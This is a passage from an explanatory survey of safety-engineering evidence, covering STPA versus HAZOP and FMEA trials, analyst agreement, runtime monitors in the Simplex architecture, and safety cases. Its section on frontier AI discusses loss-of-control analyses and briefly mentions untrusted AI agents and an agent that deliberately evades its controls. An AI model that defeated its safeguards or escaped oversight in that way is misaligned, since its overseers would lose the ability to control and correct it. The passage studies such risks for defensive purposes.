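The comparison covers one plant, and the way that plant came to be studied favoured STPA. HAZOP had already missed the flaw, so it could not do better than STPA at finding it. Suppose each method misses one flaw in ten, independently of the other. If researchers pick a plant because HAZOP missed a flaw there, STPA will find that flaw nine times out of ten, even though neither method is better. A fair test would also include plants that were analysed with STPA first and later had an incident.

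STPA's developers also had a large part in the study. John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, co-wrote the study, and the account above comes from Leveson, who created the method. The STPA team did not know about the fire, but anyone who knew about it and answered the team's questions could have unintentionally given hints. A full comparison would also count each team's unnecessary recommendations, because a team can find more flaws by listing more possibilities. Even so, a smaller team with less time found a flaw that an expert HAZOP had missed. That is a good reason to try STPA on a heavily automated plant, though one case is not enough to estimate how often it would help.

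Leveson argues that other published comparisons with HAZOP tend to be unfair to STPA because they pit experienced HAZOP teams against STPA beginners. Many also use very simple systems, which have few of the interactions that STPA is meant to find.

### A trial by aviation regulators

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a trial of STPA on several real aircraft systems that other teams had already assessed by standard methods. About 20 experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), its European and Brazilian counterparts, the UN's civil aviation agency and NASA learned STPA and applied it to these systems. The systems had flaws that came to light in service, which the organisers revealed only after the experts had finished. The experts found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked,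 and recommended that regulators make STPA part of safety assessment.

This trial covers more systems than the fertiliser-plant study, but its conclusions come mainly from surveys of the participants. Most of them believed that STPA would catch the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice. This is weak evidence, because the causes of the accidents were well known by then. The projects were limited in scope, and nobody tried STPA on a complete certification. The lead author is the same John Thomas, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors.

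The trial also showed why evidence from industry is hard to obtain. A company that tries a new method and finds a new hazard may delay certification by telling the regulator, so the participants saw little incentive for companies to share such results. Thomas and Van Houdt add that an STPA team needs a facilitator, a role that typically takes years of experience, so a company new to the method may do worse than the experts in these trials.

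### Experiments against fault trees and FMEA

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with fault trees and FMEA under more controlled conditions. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. The groups analysed the software of a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used a different method for each system, and no two groups used the same method on the same system. After two hours of training in a method, a group had two hours to list safety requirements for the software. The table gives the averages.

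| | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements listed | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The paper calls the first row "recall", which normally means the share of real hazards that a method finds. To measure that, the experimenters would have needed a list of the real hazards. Instead, they divided the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three, so the three shares add up to 100%. The row therefore shows which method produced the most requirements, but not how many were correct or important.

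The second row is more useful because it measures variety, such as whether a group considered both missing inputs and missing feedback. STPA scores much higher than fault trees on this measure but only slightly higher than FMEA. Each figure is an average of just three group reports.

The figures in the table imply that the STPA groups wrote about 10% more requirements per minute than the FMEA groups and about 45% more than the fault tree groups. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner nevertheless call STPA the least efficient method, because it took longest. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have found more with extra time.

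The task suited STPA, which Leveson developed partly to deal with software. A fault tree starts from an undesired event that the analyst has already chosen, so it is poorly suited to drawing up a broad list of requirements. The students also had little experience of safety analysis. The experiment gives some reason to teach STPA to beginners who work on software, but its results cannot be used to predict how experienced engineers would do with each method.

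*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) tested four methods, including FRAM and STPA. Four analysts each applied a different method to an imaginary workplace, and the study compared their results with a benchmark analysis. The analyst using STPA found the largest share of the benchmark's risks, had the second-lowest false alarm rate, and came first on a score that combines misses and false alarms. Because each method had only one analyst, however, STPA may have scored best because its analyst was the most skilled.

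The combined score is the Matthews correlation coefficient. If H is the number of hits, M misses, F false alarms and C correct rejections, it is

(H × C − F × M) / √[(H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M)]

A perfect match scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. Suppose an analyst considers 100 possible risks, of which 20 are in the benchmark, and lists 20 risks, of which 10 are in the benchmark. Then H, M and F are all 10 and C is 70, so the score is (700 − 100)/1,600, or 0.375. The analyst has classified 80% of the possible risks correctly but has missed half of the benchmark risks, and the coefficient reflects those misses better than the percentage does.

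Other comparisons apply several methods to one example and discuss the results. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* lists two studies of autonomous ships that favoured STPA. It also cites a study that applied STPA, HAZOP, FMEA and FRAM to automatic car brakes and found advantages and disadvantages in each. The *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* notes that STPA and FMEA focus on different aspects of risk and can identify different causes. An organisation with the resources for two analyses may therefore gain more from using two methods than from repeating one.

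### Whether analysts agree

A method is repeatable if different analysts who apply it to the same system reach the same results. If a method is not repeatable, a regulator who receives a hazard analysis has to consider who carried it out as well as which method they used. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) points out that analysts with different perspectives may draw different control structures. The rest of STPA builds on the control structure, so a difference there can affect every later step. The paper proposes fixed steps for drawing the control structure and a minimum set of items to check, but does not test them with several analysts.

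Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, examined whether people who used STPA or one of two related methods got the same results when they repeated an analysis, and how closely their results matched a reference analysis. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods scored only weak to moderate on both tests, with no statistically significant difference between the methods.

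The most detailed figures come from accident analysis. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 safety practitioners analysed the Uber crash in Tempe twice, four weeks apart, with CAST, the accident analysis method based on STAMP, and with two other methods. For CAST, they received a finished control structure and 17 contributory factors. They had to match each factor to a control or feedback link and then classify the failure.

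The researchers treated one analysis as a prediction of another and calculated the hit rate. Among ten of the more experienced practitioners, the median hit rate between two people using CAST was 57%, compared with 42% for each of the other methods. The study's threshold for acceptable agreement was 80%. When practitioners repeated their own CAST analysis, the average hit rate was 54%, which means that much of the disagreement cannot come from differences between people.

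These figures may overstate how well analysts agree in practice, because real investigators have to find the contributory factors and draw the control structure themselves. They may also understate it, because most participants were new to CAST and each analysis lasted only an hour. The paper also describes an earlier study of the South Korean ferry Sewol, in which analysts using CAST shared 65% of their causal factors. CAST and STPA use the same kind of control structure, so similar disagreements are likely in STPA, but these figures do not measure them. Neither study included FRAM.

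Older methods can also produce poor agreement between analysts. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, note that studies had found low reliability for some of the methods already in use in health care, where hospitals use a version of FMEA. Disagreement between analysts is therefore a reason to prefer FMEA or HAZOP to STPA only if analysts using those methods agree more.

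Organisations can partly compensate by pooling several people's analyses. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested Net-HARMS, a method related to STPA. Individuals did poorly when compared with an expert analysis, but their pooled results were significantly better. In the example of 100 possible risks, suppose three analysts work independently, each with the same hit and false alarm rates as before. The probability that all three miss a given real risk is 0.5³, or one in eight, so together they would find 17 or 18 of the 20 on average. They would also list about 26 false risks, up from 10. The Matthews coefficient would rise from 0.375 to about 0.44, a smaller gain than the extra hits suggest. The analysts may also share blind spots, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did, which would make pooling less useful.

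Language models can now carry out STPA too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) compared models from five vendors on hardware systems and found that the thoroughness of their analyses varied more than threefold. In a separate test, a program used one model to analyse the program itself. It listed 156 possible unsafe control actions and linked each to a hazard and a constraint. The links were bound to be complete because the program creates a slot for every combination of command and error type, then derives a constraint for each slot in use. The model also marked none of the 156 as inapplicable, although some types of error do not make sense for some commands. A completed STPA table is therefore poor evidence of a thorough analysis, whether a person or a model filled it in.

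### Applications to frontier AI

Several researchers have applied these methods to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and to the companies that develop it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a scenario in which a company uses an AI agent for internal research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. The paper identifies causes of harm that less structured methods, such as expert workshops, might miss. It demonstrates the method on only one scenario, so it does not measure how many more causes STPA would find than a good workshop.

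In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts for people responsible for systems that contain AI. They went through the parts of a control loop, from the controller's process model to the sensors, and asked which characteristics of AI could make each part work badly. They tried the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

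The prompts cover a simple control loop during normal operation. Barrett and colleagues leave systems with several AI agents, and systems that improve themselves, for later work. They acknowledge that there can be no evidence yet on whether the framework would apply to AI at or above human level. The framework also does not address alignment, or whether an AI system's goals match what people want.

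STAMP is a less natural fit for AI than the shared phrase "loss of control" suggests. In STAMP, control is lost whenever a system violates a safety constraint, as when train doors open between stations. AI researchers usually use the phrase to mean that people can no longer direct a system or shut it down. An analyst can use STAMP to look for ways this might happen, but it was developed for machines and organisations that do not try to defeat their own safeguards.

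In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA, FRAM and System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to a generic AI developer whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. In STECA, the analyst starts from a written description of how an organisation is supposed to work and checks whether every control loop is complete, whether someone is responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers are coordinated. AI developers do not publish such a description, so the researchers compiled one from companies' safety frameworks, other public documents and laws.

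STECA found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents mention important tasks, including the assessment of catastrophic risks, without naming anyone responsible for them. Companies may well have assigned these tasks internally, but outsiders cannot check. STPA drew attention to delays, because even a correct decision to stop a system fails if the information or approval arrives too late.

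The researchers used FRAM to describe correlated drift, in which rising workloads and pressure to be productive can lead people to relax several safeguards during the same period, each for a sensible reason. This combines Rasmussen's drift with common-cause failure, because safeguards meant to back each other up weaken together.

An experienced manager might have guessed all three problems without a formal method. The methods are more useful for making the problems specific than for discovering them. STECA, for example, lists the tasks that have no named owner, and a company can then address them one by one.

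Carlucci and colleagues discarded two of the patterns from their FRAM analysis, one because the safeguards they had assumed made it unrealistic, and the other because it was ordinary software quality management. FRAM normally treats technology as stable, so they had to change that assumption for an AI agent. It also assumes that people and machines are trying to do their jobs, so it would not cover an agent that deliberately evaded its controls. They used language models to suggest scenarios and patterns, and they describe the results as candidates.

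Public documents contained enough information to build plausible models. But FRAM is meant to describe work as people actually do it, and the researchers had only descriptions of how it is supposed to be done. Without operational data, they could not confirm that correlated drift occurs at any developer or measure how serious it is. They also could not estimate how likely or severe the hazards were, so they did not rank them. A developer could use the results as a checklist but would need its own records to decide what to fix first.

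One proposal is that regulators require developers to report regularly on how their safeguards perform. Independent auditors would see the full data in confidence, and the public would get summaries. If developers agreed, auditors could compare the patterns identified by the analysis with several years of records to find out whether it had predicted anything.

### Effects on accident rates

None of these studies measured accidents, and no published study appears to show that using STPA, FRAM or STECA reduces them. Leveson writes that experience in aviation, defence and the car industry shows that the STAMP-based approach is much more effective than older ones, but cites no accident rates. The closest thing to a measured benefit comes from Google. Mylius reports that two engineers there spent five months working part-time on an STPA of a service and found defects, and that Google judged in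 hindsight that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This estimate concerns the service's reliability rather than injuries.

Serious accidents are so rare that a direct test would be very hard to carry out. Suppose one plant in a thousand has a serious accident each year and STPA would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, each group needs about

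7.84 × (0.001 + 0.0005) / (0.001 − 0.0005)² ≈ 47,000

plant-years of observation. In an industry of 400 plants, with half using STPA, that would take about 235 years. The lack of such a study is therefore a weak argument against the method. It also means that nobody can justify the cost of STPA by pointing to accidents it has been shown to prevent.

Finding a hazard also does not prevent an accident if the company fails to act on it, as happened after the Bhopal audit. A study of accident rates would therefore test the managers' response as well as the method, and a good method might show no benefit in a company that ignored its findings.

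Researchers could get an answer sooner by studying minor incidents, because these are much more common. Two teams could analyse each new plant before it starts up, one with HAZOP and one with STPA, and deposit their findings with a third party. After a few years, independent judges could check which incidents each team had predicted and how many of its warnings had been unnecessary. Because the plants would enter the study before anyone knew what would go wrong, it would avoid the selection problem in the fertiliser-plant comparison.

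## Designs that limit interaction so that analysis by parts works

Engineers can also design a system so that its parts affect each other only in documented ways. Simon found near-decomposability common in nature, and designers can impose it too. London's Docklands Light Railway, for example, runs automatic trains on tracks that people cannot easily reach, under a signalling system that controls all traffic. McDermid and colleagues note that such railways have a good safety record and contrast them with driverless cars, which operate in surroundings that nobody controls.

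### Partitioning in aircraft computers

Airliners traditionally had a separate computer system for each function, such as the autopilot or flight management. A fault in one rarely spread, because the computers shared almost nothing. But they all need space, power, cooling and maintenance, and *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999), a study for the FAA and NASA, counts as many as 50 processors among the major functions of a large airliner. Integrated modular avionics (IMA) instead runs several functions on one shared computer system. A faulty program could then overwrite other programs' data or keep them waiting for the processor.

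Partitioning keeps programs on the same computer from interfering with each other by separating them in memory and in time. Whenever a program reads or writes data, a hardware unit checks the address against a table of the addresses that program may use. A small piece of trusted software, the kernel, sets up the table. To separate programs in time, the kernel can give each a fixed slot in a repeating schedule, so a program stuck in an endless loop uses up only its own slot.

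Rushby's standard for partitioning requires that a program's behaviour and speed not depend on what the programs in other partitions do. Engineers can then test the program on the real computer with the other partitions empty, and the results still hold once the other programs are added. Without partitioning, a fault in a minor program could bring down a critical one, so engineers would have to develop every program on the computer to the strictest standard any of them needs.

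Partitioning does not protect against failure of the shared computer, so aircraft carry spares. Nor does it stop a program from sending wrong data through a permitted channel. It also wastes capacity, because each slot has to be long enough for the slowest possible run. Rushby notes that the slowest run commonly takes twice as long as the average one, which would leave about half the reserved time idle.

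Multi-core processors make separation harder because they run several programs at once, and those programs may compete for the same memory and internal connections. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) warns that one program can slow another considerably even if they exchange no data. A manufacturer may test its programs separately if it has verified robust partitioning. Otherwise, it must have all the software running in the final configuration when it tests any program still exposed to interference.

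### What certification allows engineers to reuse

*AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), guidance from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, calls a system composable if adding a new program does not invalidate what engineers have already verified about the existing ones. The manufacturer can then add a program without retesting all the others.

Reuse on a different aircraft is more limited. EASA gives formal credit only for equipment with its own authorisation, which can cover the shared computer alone or the computer with its programs. The aircraft manufacturer must still show that it uses the equipment within published conditions and that all the programs together do not demand more than the computer can provide. In the United States, the FAA's *AC 20-148* (2004) also lets a supplier obtain an acceptance letter for a reusable software component, which can then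 receive full or partial credit in later projects. EASA considers these letters incompatible with its system.

Both regulators thus let engineers reuse evidence about a component, but not a conclusion that it is safe in every aircraft. This is consistent with Leveson's point that nobody can judge a valve's safety without knowing the plant it is used in.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

To combine separately tested parts, engineers need to know what each part requires of the others. An assume-guarantee contract states what a part will do, provided that its surroundings meet certain conditions. The basic rule for combining two parts is:

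- Part 1 guarantees G whenever A holds.
- Part 2 guarantees A.
- Therefore the pair guarantees G.

Take an automatic braking function and the sensor that detects obstacles for it. The car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Its brakes take 0.3 seconds to act and then slow it by 6 metres per second every second, so it stops within

20 × 0.3 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 6 + 33.3 = 39.3 metres.

The braking function can therefore guarantee that the car will stop before it hits a stationary obstacle (G), as long as the sensor reports the obstacle when it is at least 45 metres away (A). If the sensor guarantees A, the car stops with more than five metres to spare. The two suppliers do not need to see each other's designs. The manufacturer can replace the sensor with one that guarantees 60 metres without redoing the analysis of the brakes.

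This example covers only normal operation. Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, points out that certification also has to consider failures of parts, so contracts need guarantees for those cases too. A sensor's contract might guarantee that it reports when mud has blinded it, and the braking function's contract might guarantee that it brings the car gently to a halt in response. Rushby grades such guarantees by how far they fall short of normal service. If a part's own faults and its neighbours' guarantees are no worse than a given grade, the part itself must not fall below that grade. Otherwise, one part's failure could degrade a second part, which would degrade the first further, and so on.

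He also advises against letting one part wait for another. A sender that waits for the receiver to confirm every message may wait forever if the receiver has failed, even though confirmation seems to make communication more reliable.

### Where contracts break down

The rule is logically valid, so a wrong conclusion must come from a false premise. An unstated assumption can easily make a premise false. The figures above, for example, assume a dry road. If a wet road halves the braking force, the car needs 6 + 66.7 = 72.7 metres to stop and hits the obstacle, even though the sensor met its specification. Ariane 5's navigation unit had a similar problem because its specification omitted the new rocket's trajectory.

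Circular dependence is harder to notice. Suppose hard braking tips the car's nose down, so the sensor detects only road. The sensor then guarantees A only if the braking is gentle, and the braking is gentle only if the sensor gives early warning. Each contract may be correct, but together they don't prove that either guarantee holds, because both contracts remain true if the sensor misses the obstacle and the car brakes hard. Engineers can sometimes break the circle by considering time. If each part's behaviour at one moment depends only on the other's behaviour at earlier moments, and both start correctly, then both stay correct.

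Parts can also affect each other through their physical surroundings, in ways their contracts might not mention. Rushby gives the example of Concorde's tyres, which normally interacted with the aircraft through the load they carried and the heat they gave off after take-off. In July 2000, debris from a burst tyre struck a wing and led to a fuel leak and a fire, and 113 people died. A tyre has no planned connection with a fuel tank, and on another aircraft the same burst might have been harmless. Rushby concludes that separate certification is not feasible in general, and limits his proposal to software running on a partitioned computer.

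Even software functions that run on separate computers can interact through the equipment they control. Airliners traditionally used an autothrottle to control engine thrust and a separate autopilot to control pitch. Thrust and pitch both affect the aircraft's speed and flight path, so each system kept disturbing what the other was holding steady. According to Rushby's 1999 study, this artificial separation led to some of the complicated autopilot modes that confuse pilots and have contributed to fatal crashes. He hoped that shared computers would let designers combine such functions. Rushby's later paper, *Compositional Assurance*, lists interaction "through the plant", meaning the physical process under control, among the interfaces that engineers may overlook.

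A learned component adds a different difficulty, because its supplier can usually offer only a statistical guarantee. Suppose the sensor uses a neural network that misses one obstacle in 1,000, and that the brakes break their contract once in a million stops. Then

P(car fails to stop) ≤ 0.001 + 0.000001 = 0.001001.

This bound holds even if the two failures are related, which makes it safer to use than the product of probabilities used for the two cooling pumps. The sensor accounts for almost all of the bound, so better brakes would hardly lower it. If 10,000 cars each met one such obstacle a day, the contract would allow about ten collisions daily.

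### Closed-loop verification

A proof about the learned component could replace the statistical guarantee. The proofs described earlier for collision-avoidance networks cover the network's advice for a range of inputs, but not what happens to the aircraft when it follows that advice. Following the advice changes the aircraft's position, which changes the network's next input. Closed-loop verification covers this whole cycle.

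The program starts with a set of possible states, such as every position and speed within certain limits. It calculates the range of commands the network could give in those states, then the set of states those commands could lead to, and repeats both steps until it has covered the period of interest. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, the system is safe for that period, provided the model of its motion is right.

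The sets have complicated shapes, so the program encloses each in a simpler one, and the excess accumulates. Specialists call this the wrapping effect. For example, a square might turn by 45 degrees at every step. If the program encloses it in an upright box each time and calculates the next step from that box, the box's sides grow by a factor of √2 per step. After eight steps the square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide and may overlap a forbidden state that the system can never reach.

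Curved enclosures fit more closely but take longer to compute. Splitting the starting set into small cells also helps, but with 100 divisions per variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 cells and one with six has a trillion. If the network uses a camera, the program would also need a mathematical model of every image the camera might produce.

### The Simplex architecture

With runtime assurance, engineers do not have to prove anything about the network. They assume that it may do anything, and use a monitor to check the system while it runs. The slides *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* connect this approach with contracts, which supply the conditions that the monitor checks.

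The best-known form is the Simplex architecture. It has an untrusted controller that performs well, a simple fallback controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches control between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models (2026)* emphasises that the fallback does not have to do the same job as the untrusted controller. For a delivery robot, it may only need to return the robot to its path or stop it. The monitor for combined agent updates also blocks unsafe actions, but Simplex requires a fallback that can bring the system back to safety as well.

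The switching rule has to ensure that the fallback never takes over too late. Let R be the set of recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. Let N(x) be all the states the system could pass through between the present state x and the next check if the untrusted controller stays in charge. The rule is:

Leave the untrusted controller in charge only if every state in N(x) is in R.

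If the system is in R and the condition holds, the system will still be in R at the next check. If the condition fails, the fallback takes over immediately, while the system can still recover. A system that starts in R therefore stays safe whatever the untrusted controller does. A monitor that waited until the system had left R would switch to the fallback too late.

In the braking example, the fallback is to brake. Suppose the monitor checks every T seconds, and in the worst case the untrusted controller accelerates by 3 metres per second every second until the next check. The speed then rises from v to w = v + 3T, and the car needs a distance of at least

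vT + 1.5T² + 0.3w + w²/12.

The first two terms are the distance covered before the next check, and the others are the stopping distance from the higher speed. At 20 metres per second this gives:

| Time between checks | Distance at which the fallback must take over |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 42.4 metres |
| 0.5 seconds | 55.3 metres |
| 1 second | 72.5 metres |

The sensor guarantees a warning only at 45 metres, so the monitor must always allow for an obstacle just beyond that distance. The car can travel at 72 km/h if the monitor checks ten times a second, but has to slow to about 63 km/h if it checks only twice a second, even on an empty road. Slow monitoring therefore reduces performance, as does underestimating what the fallback can do.

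### Recent results with neural controllers

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) combined Simplex with partitioning. They ran a neural controller and its trusted fallback on the same chip, separated by a hypervisor, which is a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines.

In their first experiment, a small network balanced a rod upright on a motor-driven arm. Every two milliseconds, the monitor checked whether the rod was still in a region from which the fallback could recover it. The monitor also switched to the fallback if the network's answer was late, a real risk because the slowest answer took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. When someone pushed the rod hard, the fallback steadied it and then returned control to the network.

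The monitor checked the current state but did not predict the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires this prediction, but they left it out to save time. They argue that their estimate of the recoverable region was smaller than the true region, and the problem never arose in their tests. That is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but safety then depends on a margin of unknown size instead of a proof.

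Their second experiment used a wheeled rover in a corridor about two metres wide. The monitor limited the rover's speed near obstacles and stopped it if it came too close. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within the sensor's 100-millisecond cycle. The researchers kept the safety zones at the sides small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops. They justified this partly on the grounds that the network could not command more than 1 metre per second. But they then simulated an attack that doubled the network's commands, which removed that limit. The rover still finished the course, but safety at its sides had come to depend on a speed limit in the network, the component the researchers had declared untrustworthy.

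Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, tried to reduce unnecessary switching from a learned controller to a fallback on a robot that must stay within a metre of its planned path. They prepared several fallback controllers and calculated in advance, for each controller and each range of path curvature, the states from which it could provably recover. While driving, the robot estimates the curvature ahead and uses only the results for the bends it could soon meet. The learned controller stays in control as long as at least one fallback could recover from the predicted state. A state that would be unrecoverable on a sharp right-hand bend therefore causes no switch when the path bends left.

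The architecture kept the robot safe when the researchers injected faults, and it also protected a physical robot whose controller had learned by imitation. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide and 4.13 at worst, less than 10% of the time available in each control cycle. Designers have to plan for the worst case, which was almost 150 times the average.

Their proof covers a simple model of the robot's motion that leaves out some effects present in real robots, so the researchers used a more detailed simulation to find how far ahead the monitor should predict, then compared the result with the real robot. The guarantee also depends on a correct estimate of the curvature. Both studies are good evidence that the switching is fast enough for small machines, but neither ran long enough to measure how often the protection fails.

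A monitor also needs to know the state of the system. If it detects obstacles with the same neural network as the controller, it will miss the same pedestrians. Nesti and colleagues based their rover's monitor on laser distance measurements and left the camera to the untrusted controller. *Synergistic Simplex (2026)* similarly recommends different algorithms or types of sensor, because learned components tend to share faults. Laser measurements can show that something is in the way, but not that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road.

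### Systems with no safe fallback

Many machines can be made safe by stopping them. A train at a red signal is usually safe, and so is a factory robot with its power off. But an aircraft can't stop in flight, and a ventilator that stops may kill the patient. Even a car can be dangerous when it stops, as when a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane.

The fallback then has to keep the system working. An aircraft's fallback would have to keep flying and eventually land, perhaps with a failed engine. Such a fallback is far more complicated than a brake and therefore harder to verify. If engineers can verify it for only a few situations, the recoverable set R is small, and the monitor will rarely switch to the better controller. If no fallback can recover from a situation, the switching rule can only try to keep the system out of it, and it cannot do that when the cause is external, such as a bird strike.

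Designers often make a human operator the fallback. If a driver needs five seconds to look up and brake, a car at 72 km/h covers 100 metres before it starts to slow down. To stop in time, the monitor would have to hand over control more than 130 metres from the obstacle, and the Uber software in Tempe recognised the collision far too late for that. McDermid and colleagues accept that returning control to a person is sometimes impracticable or unethical, and ask designers to show how the machine will stay safe by itself when it leaves the conditions it was built for.

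One machine's fallback can also endanger another. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops (2026)* describes a version of Simplex in which each of several agents has its own safeguard, and warns that engineers must then also consider how the protected controllers interact. Suppose one car follows another at 72 km/h and needs 0.4 seconds to react. If both brake equally hard, a gap of 8 metres is enough. But if the front car's fallback brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car can brake at only 6 m/s², the gap must be at least 16.3 metres. The rear car's contract must therefore include an assumption about how hard the front car may brake, but on a public road the front car's manufacturer may not have promised any such limit.

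## Safety cases for systems that are only partly understood

A carmaker that assumes something about how hard other cars brake should write down the assumption and the reasons for it. Such assumptions usually go in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company that builds or runs the system writes the case, and a regulator or customer decides whether to accept it. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

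A safety case can cover a component that nobody fully understands, because engineers may use any evidence that bears on safety. If they cannot explain how a neural network recognises people, they can report how often it fails and argue that something else will catch the failures.

### Claims, argument and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the brakes stop the shuttle within five metres". Evidence is a record that establishes a fact, such as the results of a brake test. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, so that readers don't have to guess. In this example, the argument could be that the test track was at least as slippery as any road on the route.

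Consider an invented driverless shuttle that runs through a town centre in daylight at up to 18 km/h. A neural network looks for pedestrians in its camera images, and a laser scanner stops the shuttle if anything is directly ahead. A much shortened safety case might contain these claims:

| Claim | Concerns | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The shuttle is acceptably safe on its route | System | Claims 2 and 3 |
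| 2. The developers have found the hazardous situations on the route | System | Hazard analysis, trial drives |
| 3. The shuttle stops for people in its path in all but one in 50,000 encounters | System | Claims 4, 5 and 6 |
| 4. The detector reports people in time in all but one in 1,000 encounters | Component | Tests on labelled recordings |
| 5. The scanner catches all but one in 100 of the people the detector misses | Component | Tests with dummies |
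| 6. The brakes fail at most once in a million stops | Component | Brake tests, maintenance records |

The argument moves from components to the system at the step where claims 4, 5 and 6 support claim 3. Their figures combine to give 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.000001 = 0.000011, or about one in 91,000, which is better than claim 3 requires. Claim 5 concerns only the people the detector misses, so multiplying the first two figures does not assume that the two devices fail independently. But the evidence for claim 5 must then concern those people too. Tests with dummies standing in the open provide little evidence about them, because they may be half hidden behind a parked van, where the scanner is also less reliable.

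Engineers can also go wrong at this step by counting missed images instead of missed people. Suppose the detector examines 20 images of each person as the shuttle approaches, and tests show that it misses people in 1% of images. If the misses were independent, it would almost never miss someone in all 20. But the same 1% could come from one person in 100 whom the detector misses in every image, perhaps because of an unusual coat. The test score is the same in both cases, but in the second the detector fails ten times as often as claim 4 allows.

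Claim 1 also needs support from outside the vehicle. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, US investigators named several contributing factors that no test of the detector could have revealed. Burton and colleagues list Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of safety drivers and lack of measures against their growing complacency, as well as weak state oversight of testing. What looked like footpaths between the carriageways may also have encouraged people to cross there. A safety case for that car would have needed a claim that the driver would take over in time, and Uber would have had little evidence for it.

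### AMLAS, SACE and the BIG argument

Researchers at the University of York have published step-by-step methods for building such cases. AMLAS covers a machine-learned component, and SACE covers the whole autonomous system in its surroundings. In both methods, developers finish each phase by filling in a ready-made argument pattern with their results. Together, the completed patterns form a safety case.

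| Method | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | The system's safety requirements and the component's role in it | Requirements for the component, datasets, a trained model, test results, and an argument that the model meets its requirements |
| SACE | A description of what the system should do | A defined operating domain, hazardous scenarios, a safe operating concept, system requirements, and an argument for the whole system |
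| BIG argument | The arguments above, with an account of benefits, harms and who bears them | One argument that relates safety to other ethical concerns |

A SACE team first defines where and when the shuttle may run and checks that definition. McDermid and colleagues note that the same robot can pose different hazards in a retirement home and in a factory. The team then looks for hazards one scenario at a time and writes a safe operating concept, which might require the shuttle to slow to walking pace outside a school. It derives safety requirements and a design from this concept. It also works upwards from failures, including misclassifications by the network, to check whether the concept still holds. The remaining phases cover verification and operation outside the intended domain.

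When the design gives a task to a learned component, the team switches to AMLAS. The team turns "stop for people in the path" into a requirement for the detector, including how well it must perform in rain or low sun. It then specifies the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. After training the model, the team tests it on data kept back from training, then again inside the vehicle. Two further York methods connect the levels. In the first, the team uses a modified HAZOP to look for errors in the machine's representation of its surroundings. In the second, it looks for dangerous decisions.

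These methods make it harder to forget a step, but filling in a pattern does not make its claims true. SACE's pattern for the operating context includes the claim that the relevant scenarios are "completely and correctly identified". Nobody can establish this for a town centre, where a street market or a runaway pram may appear on any day. The team would have to weaken the claim and explain how the shuttle copes with scenarios missing from the list. The semantic gap limits AMLAS in a similar way. AMLAS can support the claim that the detector meets its requirements, but somebody still has to show that those requirements were the right ones.

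*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Ibrahim Habli, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at York, places these methods within a wider argument. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument is meant to weigh safety against concerns such as privacy and fairness, combine the social and technical parts of the case, and build on established safety practice. It covers general-purpose AI models as well as narrow components, with particular attention to hazards that emerge from a model's new capabilities.

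Fairness can matter even when the average risk is acceptable. Suppose 1% of the people the shuttle meets use wheelchairs, and the detector misses one in 20 of them. Missed wheelchair users then make up only 0.05% of all encounters, so the detector can still satisfy claim 4. But if it misses exactly one person in 1,000 overall, it is about 100 times as likely to miss a wheelchair user as anyone else. The BIG argument would reveal this disparity, but people with the authority to decide would still have to determine how much delay or cost the town should accept to correct it.

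### Recording doubts as defeaters

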